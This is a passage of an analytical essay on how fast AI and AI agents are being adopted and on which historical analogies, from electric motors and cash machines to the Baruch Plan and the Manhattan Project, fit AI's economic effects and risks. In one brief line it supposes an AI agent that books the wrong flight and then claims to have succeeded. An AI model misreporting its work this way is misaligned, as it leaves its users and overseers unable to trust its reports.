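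These answers rule out a large effect at most firms, but not a small one. If a firm turned a 2.2% saving in hours entirely into extra sales, sales per employee would rise by only about 2%, and few executives could distinguish that from ordinary business fluctuations. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. Their answers are also about a year old by December 2026, and AI has improved a lot since.

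### Why surveys of firms disagree

Official and consultancy surveys report very different rates of AI use. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. *Generative AI statistics* (2026), a collection of figures from the software company HatchWorks, cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 88% of organisations used AI.

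Part of the difference arises because a percentage of firms counts every firm equally, whatever its size. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with five employees each and one firm with 505, and that 15 small firms and the large one use AI. Then 16% of firms use AI, but 58% of employees work at a firm that does. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) shows that American employment is similarly concentrated, with firms of at least 250 employees making up 0.9% of firms and having 56% of employees. At the end of 2025, the Census Bureau's rate was 18% of firms, while an Atlanta Fed survey of executives found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI. The Atlanta Fed figure does not measure how many of those people use AI themselves.

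Allen considers these differences in sampling and weighting the most important reason for the gap. But Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) reports that the Census Bureau's figure rises only to 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting seems to account for about a quarter of the 60-point gap, so the other causes must matter more than Allen suggests.

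One of them is the wording of the question. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services", which excludes much of marketing and administration. In November it changed this to "any of its business functions", and the rate jumped from 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new wording. The comparable European survey asks separately about eight technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning. A manager who doesn't think of a transcription program as AI may say no to the American question and yes to the European one. The St. Louis Fed used the relationship between the two kinds of question in Europe to predict an American rate of 34% for early 2025, twice what the new question found that November.

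Survey results also depend on who answers. About one in ten respondents to the Census survey don't know whether their business uses AI. Senior executives may know more, but Allen notes that they may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau: AI used in producing goods or services | October 2025 | 10% of US firms |
| Census Bureau: AI used in any business function | November 2025 | 17% of US firms |
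| The same question | October 2026 | 24% of US firms |
| The same question, weighted by employment | By May 2026 | 32% |
| Atlanta Fed: executives' answers, weighted by employment | November 2025 | 78% |
| McKinsey: AI used in at least one business function | 2025 | 88% of organisations |

Seven of the 14 points between the first row and the third appeared when the question changed, so comparing those rows could mislead an official into concluding that adoption more than doubled in a year. The McKinsey figure is high partly because a company with 50,000 employees counts as an adopter even if only one department uses AI. Use inside firms is often narrow. A Census Bureau poster on the National Academies website reports that 65% of firms' uses of AI cover only one to three worker tasks.

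### Fast uptake and slow effects

Unlike the first buyers of computers and internet connections, people could try ChatGPT for free on devices they already owned. By 2022, 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a home with internet access. Beginners could also type a request in ordinary English without learning commands.

Falling prices have helped as well. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some prices fell much faster. The cost of answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy dropped 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Lower prices can't explain why individuals started using chatbots that were already free, but they allow companies to offer better models at no charge, and they matter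 a great deal to firms that pay for each use.

Low cost also makes the number of users a weaker sign of value. An employer who bought a PC in 1984 must have expected it to earn back its price, whereas someone who opens a free chatbot risks only a few minutes. Bick and colleagues point out that equal rates of adoption at work don't imply equal benefits.

These advantages don't change how a firm organises its work. A worker who finishes a report an hour early produces more only if there is other useful work to do, and the report may still wait a week for approval. Bick and colleagues find that clerical workers use AI less than predicted from their tasks, and mention modest technical skills, data privacy and compliance rules as possible reasons. Cheaper models may not help much with these. But the researchers also find that people who use AI for one part of their work tend to start using it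 for others, so some of the delay may be the time people need to learn.

The economic data are consistent with small effects so far. The St. Louis Fed found that American industries where the share of workers using AI was ten percentage points higher had 2.9 points more productivity growth, relative to their earlier trends, between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025. If AI had caused all of that difference, 43% adoption would have raised productivity by about 12%, more than five times the share of hours that workers say they save. The St. Louis Fed warns that the link is not causal, and most of it probably reflects other differences between industries.

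Employment data are even harder to read. Esposito and Zhang found no sign that industries more exposed to language models had lost more jobs through the first quarter of 2026. But in their model, an efficiency gain that spreads over seven years reduces paid hours by at most 0.23%, too little for payroll statistics to distinguish from no effect. Effects on particular groups may show up earlier. Esposito and Zhang cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations.

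### Which "fastest in history" claims survive

The claim that AI is spreading faster is strongest for personal use. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, 62% of working-age Americans used generative AI. The internet took about seven years from 1995 to reach 60%, and computers took more than a decade to reach even 40%. But AI's lead over the internet depends on the start date. Counted from the release of GPT-2, AI also took about seven years. At work, AI has spread faster than computers for any comparable start dates, but faster than the internet only when counted from the release of ChatGPT.

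The evidence here doesn't support HatchWorks's claim that generative AI is the "fastest-adopted enterprise technology on record". The Census adoption rate was 24% of firms almost four years after ChatGPT's release, and none of these surveys asked firms the same question about computers or the internet when those were equally new.

The broader claim, that AI has spread faster than any technology in history, has even less support. Bick and colleagues compared AI only with computers and the internet, not with smartphones, antibiotics or hybrid corn. Charts that go further back often use different kinds of start date for different technologies. For example, *Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, charts generative AI alongside electrification. It notes that electricity took about three decades to reach 10% of American homes after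 Edison's power station opened in 1882. That station served only part of Manhattan, so most households could not get electricity until a power line reached them, whereas anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT within days of its launch.

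## Are AI agents taken up like machines, software or workers?

Most surveys of AI at work count people who ask a chatbot for help. Adopting an AI agent is a bigger step for a firm, because someone has to give it work and let it act. No earlier technology is an obvious match, so some people expect agents to spread as electric motors did, while others compare them to business software or new employees. People who worry about jobs mention cash machines, which coexisted with bank tellers for decades, or the engines that replaced horses.

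For each comparison, the table covers three of the check's five questions by giving the prediction, the past cause and the critical difference. The other two questions, whether the cause is present now and what observation would test the comparison, need more discussion.

| Source case | Prediction for agents | Cause of the past outcome | Difference that would break the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
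| Electric motors | Small gains for decades, then large ones | Factories had to change their layout first | Agents fit into existing jobs, or do the reorganising themselves |
| Business software | Quick purchases, with most of the benefit years later | Firms had to adapt their data and procedures | Agents cope with messy records and old systems as people do |
| New hires | Very fast spread once agents can do whole jobs | A capable person fits into a workplace built for people | Agents can't learn on the job or answer for mistakes |
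| Cash machines | Less labour for each unit of output, but about as many jobs | Lower costs led banks to open more branches | Demand grows too little, or agents take the remaining tasks too |
| Engines and horses | The jobs disappear | Engines came to do all of the work more cheaply | People keep tasks that agents can't do, or move to new ones |

### Agents as machines

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known advocates of comparing AI with electrification. Narayanan's slides on their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compare the last stage of AI's spread, when firms change their organisation and business models, to the electrification of factories. Factories gained most from electric motors after rearranging their machines, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to gain most from AI after making similar changes.

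For steam power, the equivalent was moving workers into factories, and for computing it was reshaping administration (IMF, 2025). The IMF also gives another reason for delay. According to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, the gains from steam came only after 1830 because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy. Similarly, if agents doubled output in industries that make up 3% of the economy, total output would rise by only 3%.

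Narayanan and Kapoor also expect safety concerns to slow adoption wherever mistakes could have serious consequences. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether an offender will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

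*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, objects that these examples come from the most cautious institutions, whereas the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis software, but doctors began typing treatment plans into ChatGPT without approval. They could do this because a chatbot fits into their work much as a human assistant does. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The American Medical Association's figure for second opinions is about 12%, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The two surveys probably differ in whom they asked and what they counted.

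This objection is stronger for chatbots than for agents. A doctor can consult a chatbot privately, but an agent that updates patients' records needs a login and editing permissions that only the hospital can grant. Organisations can therefore delay agents more easily than they could delay chatbots.

The AI Futures Project also argues that the only adopters who matter much are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so they could automate AI research while insurers are still discussing whether to adopt agents. This argument may be right about how fast AI improves, but the insurers' regulator can't use it to predict when agents will handle claims.

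Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* predicts slow effects even if AI capabilities advance rapidly, and says that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone doubt this view. Evidence about what firms do with AI can therefore count against the forecast, but a benchmark score alone can't. The one exception is that Narayanan and Kapoor think they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

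Kapoor and colleagues have since given that possibility more attention. In their November 2026 restatement, they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but the first item on their research agenda is how to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. They also treat slow institutions as something to reform. For example, if clinical trials delay drugs that AI discovers, they want to know whether testing could safely be faster. An official can therefore accept the comparison with electrification without accepting a forty-year wait, because part of the wait depends on policy.

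*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) largely accepts that AI will spread slowly but disputes the choice of technologies to compare it with. It argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. Electricity gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, whereas AI imitates the thinking itself. This difference affects uptake only if it lets organisations adopt AI without reorganising, as those who compare AI agents to new hires claim.

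### Agents as business software

A firm can buy accounting software in an afternoon but take years to get its departments to use it properly. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found a similar delay in 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. Over one year, computers added about as much to output as they cost. Over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed the difference to changes firms made alongside their computers, such as new procedures and training.

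Gains from software are delayed for the same reason as gains from electrification, but the delay is shorter. A factory owner often needed a new building to get the full benefit of electric motors, while a firm that installs software mostly has to change what people do. Someone who compares agents with software would therefore expect large gains within a decade of purchase.

Part of the cause is clearly still present, since AI agents do not fit into every business without help. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they help build tools that advise farmers on pesticides.

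But agents can also write software, which earlier business software mostly could not do. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 32% of survey respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the product itself with coding agents. If agents can also write the connections between a firm's old systems, integration will take less time than the analogy predicts. The firm will still have to decide which department should own the data and persuade staff to enter it correctly.

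### The cost of checking

Most people who compare AI with computers are optimistic, since computers eventually raised productivity. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that AI will raise it less. Computers made it quicker to find, store and send information. A spreadsheet could spread a typing error through a whole budget, but it did not get the arithmetic wrong. AI produces the writing, analysis or code itself, and can make plausible-looking mistakes.

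Someone who is accountable for the result therefore has to check it, which Frey calls the "verification tax". The net saving is the time saved on the draft minus the time spent checking it. If an agent saves three hours on drafting a contract, the firm saves one hour overall if a lawyer needs two to check it, and loses an hour if the lawyer needs four. The lawyer also needs the expertise that the agent was supposed to replace. A firm that stops training junior lawyers may eventually have nobody who can check the agent's work.

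Frey supports this with two experiments. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by about 14% on average, and novices gained the most. The work was standardised, so mistakes were easy to notice. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI tools, because they spent so much time prompting, waiting and correcting. That trial used tools from early 2025, so it is not evidence of how programmers perform with the agents of late 2026.

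The productivity statistics that Frey cites also come from early in AI's spread. American output per hour grew by about 3% a year in the late 1990s but, by one measure that adjusts for the business cycle, by only 0.2% in the year to the end of 2025. However, the 1990s boom began about 14 years after the IBM PC appeared, and ChatGPT was only three years old in 2025.

The general argument is stronger than these figures, because we can use it to predict which tasks agents will take over first. A program can test whether code runs, so checking code often takes little effort, but nobody can test a business strategy that way. Agents also do worse at open-ended work like strategy. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

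The amount of checking can fall over time, though. A manager reads everything a new employee writes in the first month and much less after a year. Firms can do the same with agents only if good work last month is a sign of good work next month.

### Agents as new hires

A firm can hire an experienced accountant without first rebuilding its office, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that agents with human abilities would spread through firms even more easily than people do. An agent could read a company's messages and documents in minutes and pick up what other copies had already learned there. Employers also struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, and a bad choice is expensive, but a firm could test one agent and then start as many copies as it needed.

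Companies hire people all the time, so Patel rejected slow diffusion as an explanation for the modest use of AI outside programming. He concluded that the models still lacked abilities that most jobs require.

The most important of these is learning on the job. Patel described a dinner at which a biologist mentioned having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that the biologist has many other small tasks that change from day to day. A person learns these from a few remarks by a colleague, while a model would need a separate training project for each.

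By Patel's own account, therefore, the cause of fast hiring is only partly present. In December 2025 he thought models might need another five to ten years to learn from experience as well as people do. He has since become much more bullish, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days later, he still says that missing learning abilities make models less productive at work. Together, these views imply light use for now and a sudden rise once models gain those abilities.

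Patel also proposed using AI companies' revenue to judge how close agents are to matching knowledge workers. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and firms would pay trillions for AI that could do the same work. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annual revenue of about $100 billion by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd. If knowledge workers' wages total $30 trillion, firms and consumers were spending $1 on these companies' AI for every $300 that knowledge workers earned. Patel had expected AI revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, so it is growing faster than he thought.

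The analogy is weakest on responsibility. Patel quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants can join an economy immediately if new things take so long to absorb. One answer is that contracts, professional licences, insurance and courts already exist for people. An immigrant engineer can sign a drawing and lose a licence for negligence, but an AI agent can't, so a person has to answer for the agent's work and again faces the burden of checking that Frey describes.

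Copying also has the drawback that a hundred copies of one agent are likely to make the same mistake, whereas a hundred clerks mostly make different mistakes and catch some of each other's.

Even so, the comparison with hiring draws attention to wages, which the comparison with electrification leaves out. A factory that replaced its steam engine with motors and changed nothing else saved only some energy, which was a tiny part of its costs. Wages are a far larger expense. In an office where they make up half of all costs, an agent that did a fifth of the work would save up to 10% of the total, before subtracting the cost of the agent and of checking its work. Firms therefore have a better reason to adopt agents before they reorganise than factory owners had to adopt motors.

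### Cash machines and horses

The economist James Bessen made the cash machine the standard example of automation that spares jobs. Between 1988 and 2004, the average number of tellers in an American urban bank branch fell from 20 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in cities. The total number of tellers in the country rose slightly between 1980 and 2010.

The number of teller jobs is the number of bank branches multiplied by the number of tellers in each. When tellers per branch fall by 35%, banks need 54% more branches to employ as many tellers as before. In cities, the number of branches rose by 43%, which made up for most of the loss. The same calculation applies to AI agents. If agents halve the labour needed for each insurance claim or legal contract, the number of claims or contracts must double for employment to stay the same.

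The usual story about cash machines and bank tellers omits two things. American states, and then Congress in 1994, removed limits on where banks could open branches, so the lower cost of running a branch was not the only reason the number of branches grew. The story also tends to stop in 2010, before customers moved to banking on their phones and the number of tellers fell from about 550,000 to about 350,000 by 2023. Cash machines had taken over one of the tellers' tasks, but phone banking gave customers much less reason to visit a branch.

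The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in the early 1980s that human labour might go the way of the horse. Demand for horses also grew alongside the first machines that competed with them. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, while railways spread. Trains took over long journeys, but people and goods still had to get to the station. Cars and tractors then replaced horses on short journeys and in the fields, and only about 3 million horses and mules were left by 1960.

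The two cases are more consistent than they seem. Employment held up while the machine did part of the work, and fell when new machines took over the rest. The predicted effect of agents on employment depends on how many of a job's tasks they leave for people, and on whether people can move to other work.

Horses are a poor guide to people on that last condition, because people can retrain, start businesses and vote for parties that promise to protect their jobs. In slides for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan predicts that most human tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. He also notes that radiologists are still in demand although nobody has identified an ability in which they outperform AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that people can't keep moving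 to new work if AI can think and robots can do physical labour. Its author holds this view only weakly, since customers may keep paying for a human in some services.

### Evidence from firms

The most detailed recent figures on agents come from the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, published in August 2026. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

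This gap fits the comparison with software better than the one with hiring. Large firms can pay for integration and have specialists to manage it. If agents were as easy to take on as new employees, small firms should be adopting them too, since they also hire people. Patel could answer that agents aren't yet good enough to count as employees, in which case the survey doesn't test his analogy.

Individual gains have not become company profits to the same extent. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same share as the year before. The histories of electrification and software would both lead us to expect this gap. Copies of an agent aren't free to run, and about one in five respondents said that running costs had limited their use of AI.

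McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, including how to redesign work around it, so it has a commercial interest in its finding that the most successful organisations do so. The flat profit figure is more credible because it is less useful for selling that advice.

The survey also shows that expectations about jobs can be unreliable. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only about half that share reported a reduction a year later. In 2026, 39% of respondents expect a reduction.

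British figures show the same mixture of growing use and few job losses. According to the ONS, the national statistics office, the share of businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. The Next Web reports from the same data that only 4% of businesses using AI said it had reduced their headcount. These figures cover all kinds of AI, and agents were the least used type in an early 2025 government survey that the consultancy Technopolis Group helped carry out.

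The cash machine and horse analogies both predict few job losses while AI agents do only part of a job, so few losses at this stage are not evidence that the cash machine analogy fits better.

### Evidence from tests of agents

Surveys can't show whether firms hold back because agents are inadequate or because the firms aren't ready, but tests of what agents can do help answer this. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

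That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, but the leading agent still falls short on most projects. Few clients would rehire a freelancer with that record, though some might if the price were low enough and they could spot the failures quickly. Freelance projects also come with a written brief and the necessary files, so they leave out much of what Patel considers hardest, such as learning how a particular office works.

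OpenAI's figures on its own staff are useful because most of the usual obstacles to adoption are missing there. Its researchers are expert users, have early access to the models and don't need permission to change how they work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

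More than half of those tasks therefore failed or needed help even in a nearly ideal workplace. This supports Patel's view that missing abilities explain part of the slow spread. The median researcher nevertheless used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. An employer that finds agents useful will evidently spend as much on them as on highly paid staff. OpenAI sells AI and pays less than list price for its own, so other firms would probably spend much less.

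### Common ground and signposts

The rival camps agree about more than their reputations suggest. In July 2025, members of both attended a workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. That November, they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. They all expect AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. Before then, they expect industries to hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust AI and build the necessary workflows, and they think people whose tasks disappear will probably find other tasks.

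They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. Such a system would be better than people at moving to new tasks, so displaced workers would have no obvious other work to move into. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed. In effect, both camps compare AI to machines until strong AGI arrives and drop the comparison afterwards, but they disagree about when or whether it will arrive.

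Some of the agreement has already weakened. The joint essay's writers all thought in 2025 that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was 2030. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Kokotajlo put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. The economist Ege Erdil put it at about 20%, with a median of 2040 for full automation. The joint essay also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which looks too cautious after AI's recent results in mathematics.

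Another of its predictions is still open. None of its authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient time but would not book a flight to London by accident and then claim to have succeeded. For AI agents, rare failures of this kind matter more than an average score because they determine how closely someone has to watch the agent.

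Firms now report growing use, uneven benefits and few job losses, which is consistent with all the analogies. The signposts below are observations on which the analogies differ.

| Signpost | Result that favours one analogy | Result that favours another |
|---|---|---|
| Use of agents after a large rise in their abilities | Jumps within months, even in firms that have changed little else (new hires) | Rises slowly until firms reorganise (motors, software) |
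| Small firms | Catch up with large ones (new hires) | Stay behind because they can't afford integration (software) |
| Where the largest gains appear | New firms designed around agents (motors) | Established firms, five to seven years after adoption (software) |
| Time people spend checking an agent's work | Falls as the agent builds a record (new hires) | Stays high wherever someone is accountable (Frey's argument) |
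| Jobs in occupations where agents do most tasks | Hold up because customers buy more (cash machines) | Fall even as output grows (horses) |

Programming can't settle the first of these, because every analogy predicts early use by programmers, who can easily test an agent's work and face little regulation. Auditing or benefits administration would be more informative, because agents might become good at the work before the rules allow anyone to rely on them. If agents matched auditors in trials but audit firms still barely used them two years later, lack of ability would no longer be a good explanation for the low use.

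Surveys that repeat their questions are the best way to track most of these signposts. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is the second in a British series. Interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses and asked, among other things, what share of staff use AI, how often they use it, how people oversee it and how the workforce will change by 2030. The agents that scored highest on the Remote Labor Index appeared months after the interviews ended in April 2026.

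The McKinsey survey also came out before that jump, so its next edition offers an early test. If the share of smaller organisations scaling agents is still near 22% in 2027, slow integration will look like a better explanation than it does now. Patel could still reply that an agent that fails on most freelance projects is not yet a capable worker. A fair test would therefore require both sides to agree beforehand on the score at which an agent counts as capable.

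## Which historical analogies suit which AI risks?

People may compare AI with a dangerous technology to estimate how likely a disaster is, describe the rivalry between the countries and companies that build AI, judge whether anyone can control its spread, or design an institution to oversee it.

Nuclear weapons appear in all four kinds of argument. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recalls that hundreds of experts signed a statement ranking the control of AI alongside the prevention of nuclear war, and that in May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating AI. The statement is about how serious the danger is, while Altman's testimony is about institutions, so someone could accept either without the other. For example, they could agree that the danger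 is that serious but doubt that AI inspectors would find anything.

### The odds of a catastrophe

No technology has yet killed most of humanity, so the base rate for such a catastrophe is zero. That figure is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to study the record if a technology had done so. Survivors would see the same history whether the risk had been low or they had been lucky.

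A record can also be too short to measure a real danger. No country has used nuclear weapons in war for 81 years. If the risk is the same every year, there is at least a one in 20 chance of going that long without nuclear use at any annual risk up to about 3.6%. The record therefore can't rule out an annual risk near zero, which would make nuclear war within the next century very unlikely, or one of 3.6%, which would make the probability about 97%.

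Even a precise estimate of the likelihood of nuclear war would not apply to AI, because it would measure how often leaders, officers and warning systems bring a crisis to the point of launch. A disaster with AI might begin with a criminal who gets help from a model, or with a system that pursues a goal nobody intended, and the history of nuclear weapons contains no cases of either.

Estimates for AI therefore rest on judgements about AI itself, and they often describe different events. *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) reports that Elon Musk sees a 10% to 20% chance of killer robots murdering everyone. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of human extinction at 50% because he has no idea how to estimate the real number. Garton Ash is more than 90% sure of some kind of disaster, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. Past cases are more useful for these smaller disasters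 because cyberattacks and industrial accidents happen often enough to have base rates. A forecaster would still have to ask whether AI changes their causes.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

Most research on the nuclear comparison concerns rivalry, control and institutions. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for works in English, then followed their reference lists. Works qualified only if they were mainly about AI risks or governance, engaged with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. They fall into four problem areas.

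| Problem area | Nuclear example | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project | Rivals will stay close behind, so developers should not leave safety work until just before they build the most powerful systems |
| International security | American safety cooperation with Russia and China | Sharing complex safety technology requires trust, because each side may expose secrets |
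| International institutions and agreements | The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles | Inspectors need a way to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones |
| Domestic safety regulation | Rules for nuclear power | Developers should have to show that certain risks stay below agreed limits |

The scholars tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses. Several use only part of the nuclear analogy. One model combines the fear that drives an arms race with the uncertainty of a race for a patent. In this model, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner, and the danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched. By contrast, a paper by Sarah Kreps in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses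 how faster development could make relations between rival states more stable.

Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI is software, changes quickly, is hard to monitor and is developed predominantly by private companies. There is also no agreement on AI's risks, whereas many critics think there was agreement on nuclear risks after the bombing of Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that the comparison can still be instructive. Nuclear strategy provides concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a new rivalry precisely. Failed policies provide warnings, and old proposals for international control make it easier to discuss equally ambitious ones today.

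This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that the analogy improves decisions. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without drawing recommendations from it, so the review mostly covers people who had found it useful. Past proposals of bold policies aren't evidence that such policies would work. A nuclear policy's failure is a warning for AI only if the cause of that failure is also present with AI.

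### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to control nuclear weapons began in March 1946, when a group of American experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer completed the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the experts thought inspections would not be enough and wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous activity itself. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the experts relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement rather than immediate punishment.

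Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose largely because Congress would accept him, presented a tougher version to the UN on 14 June. He told the delegates to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union would have to let outsiders survey its uranium at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until later. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to give up both before the Americans decided whether to go on with the deal.

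Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy all atomic bombs within three months, punish violators under their own laws and keep the veto. Only the United States had any bombs. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The combined American and Soviet stock of warheads grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

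In one of the studies that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They infer that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. But Zaidi and Dafoe's history suggests that a fairer plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspections, while many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. However the plan was redrafted, inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet secrets that mattered in a war.

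This conflict between openness and security seems the most useful part of the story for AI. An inspector who checks whether a rival is training a forbidden model might also learn how the rival trains its permitted ones. Other causes of the failure may be weaker today. Zaidi and Dafoe think the great powers know more about each other than they did in 1946, and that their economic systems are less opposed.

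Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the episode is a single case, in which one large shock could have produced a different outcome. They therefore give more weight to how officials formed their beliefs than to the failure itself. For example, a government with a monopoly on the bomb seriously discussed giving it up, which few people would have predicted. But much of the support was brief or cynical, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

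Other writers draw different lessons from the same events. ControlAI, which campaigns on AI risk, emphasises in *Cold War to Code War* how reluctant countries are to give up sovereignty. Signore Galilei suggests in *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly over superintelligent AI, but is unsure which lessons matter most. That uncertainty is appropriate, since we can't tell from one failure which change would have brought success.

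### Is AI a new Manhattan Project?

People usually cite the Baruch Plan to argue for restraint, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to argue for winning a race. In 2025 the US Department of Energy called for a "new Manhattan Project" to lead the world in AI. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* objects that the original project is a warning about what happens when science serves state power.

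In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) rejects the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project because of how companies finance AI. The project was a government programme, but AI grew out of the businesses behind search engines and online advertising, and its developers now depend on Wall Street. A colleague of Tooze's pointed out that stopping the AI boom might cause a stock market crash, which winding down the Manhattan Project would not have done. In *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, Tooze (2026) quotes a projection that investment in American data centres and related infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year.

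This difference matters for predicting whether a government would slow AI down. A president could have cancelled the bomb without ruining any investors, whereas halting AI development today would impose losses on shareholders and lenders, who would have strong reason to resist. But if investors lost confidence, AI companies would have to cut back even without a treaty, regardless of what governments wanted. The argument shows that the constraints on AI differ from those on the Manhattan Project, but not that they are weaker, and it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

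In a *Financial Times* column, which *Al Bayan* ran in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026), Tooze also argued that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, and that the larger danger came only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. The hydrogen bomb is therefore a better analogy than the Manhattan Project for a risk of human extinction.

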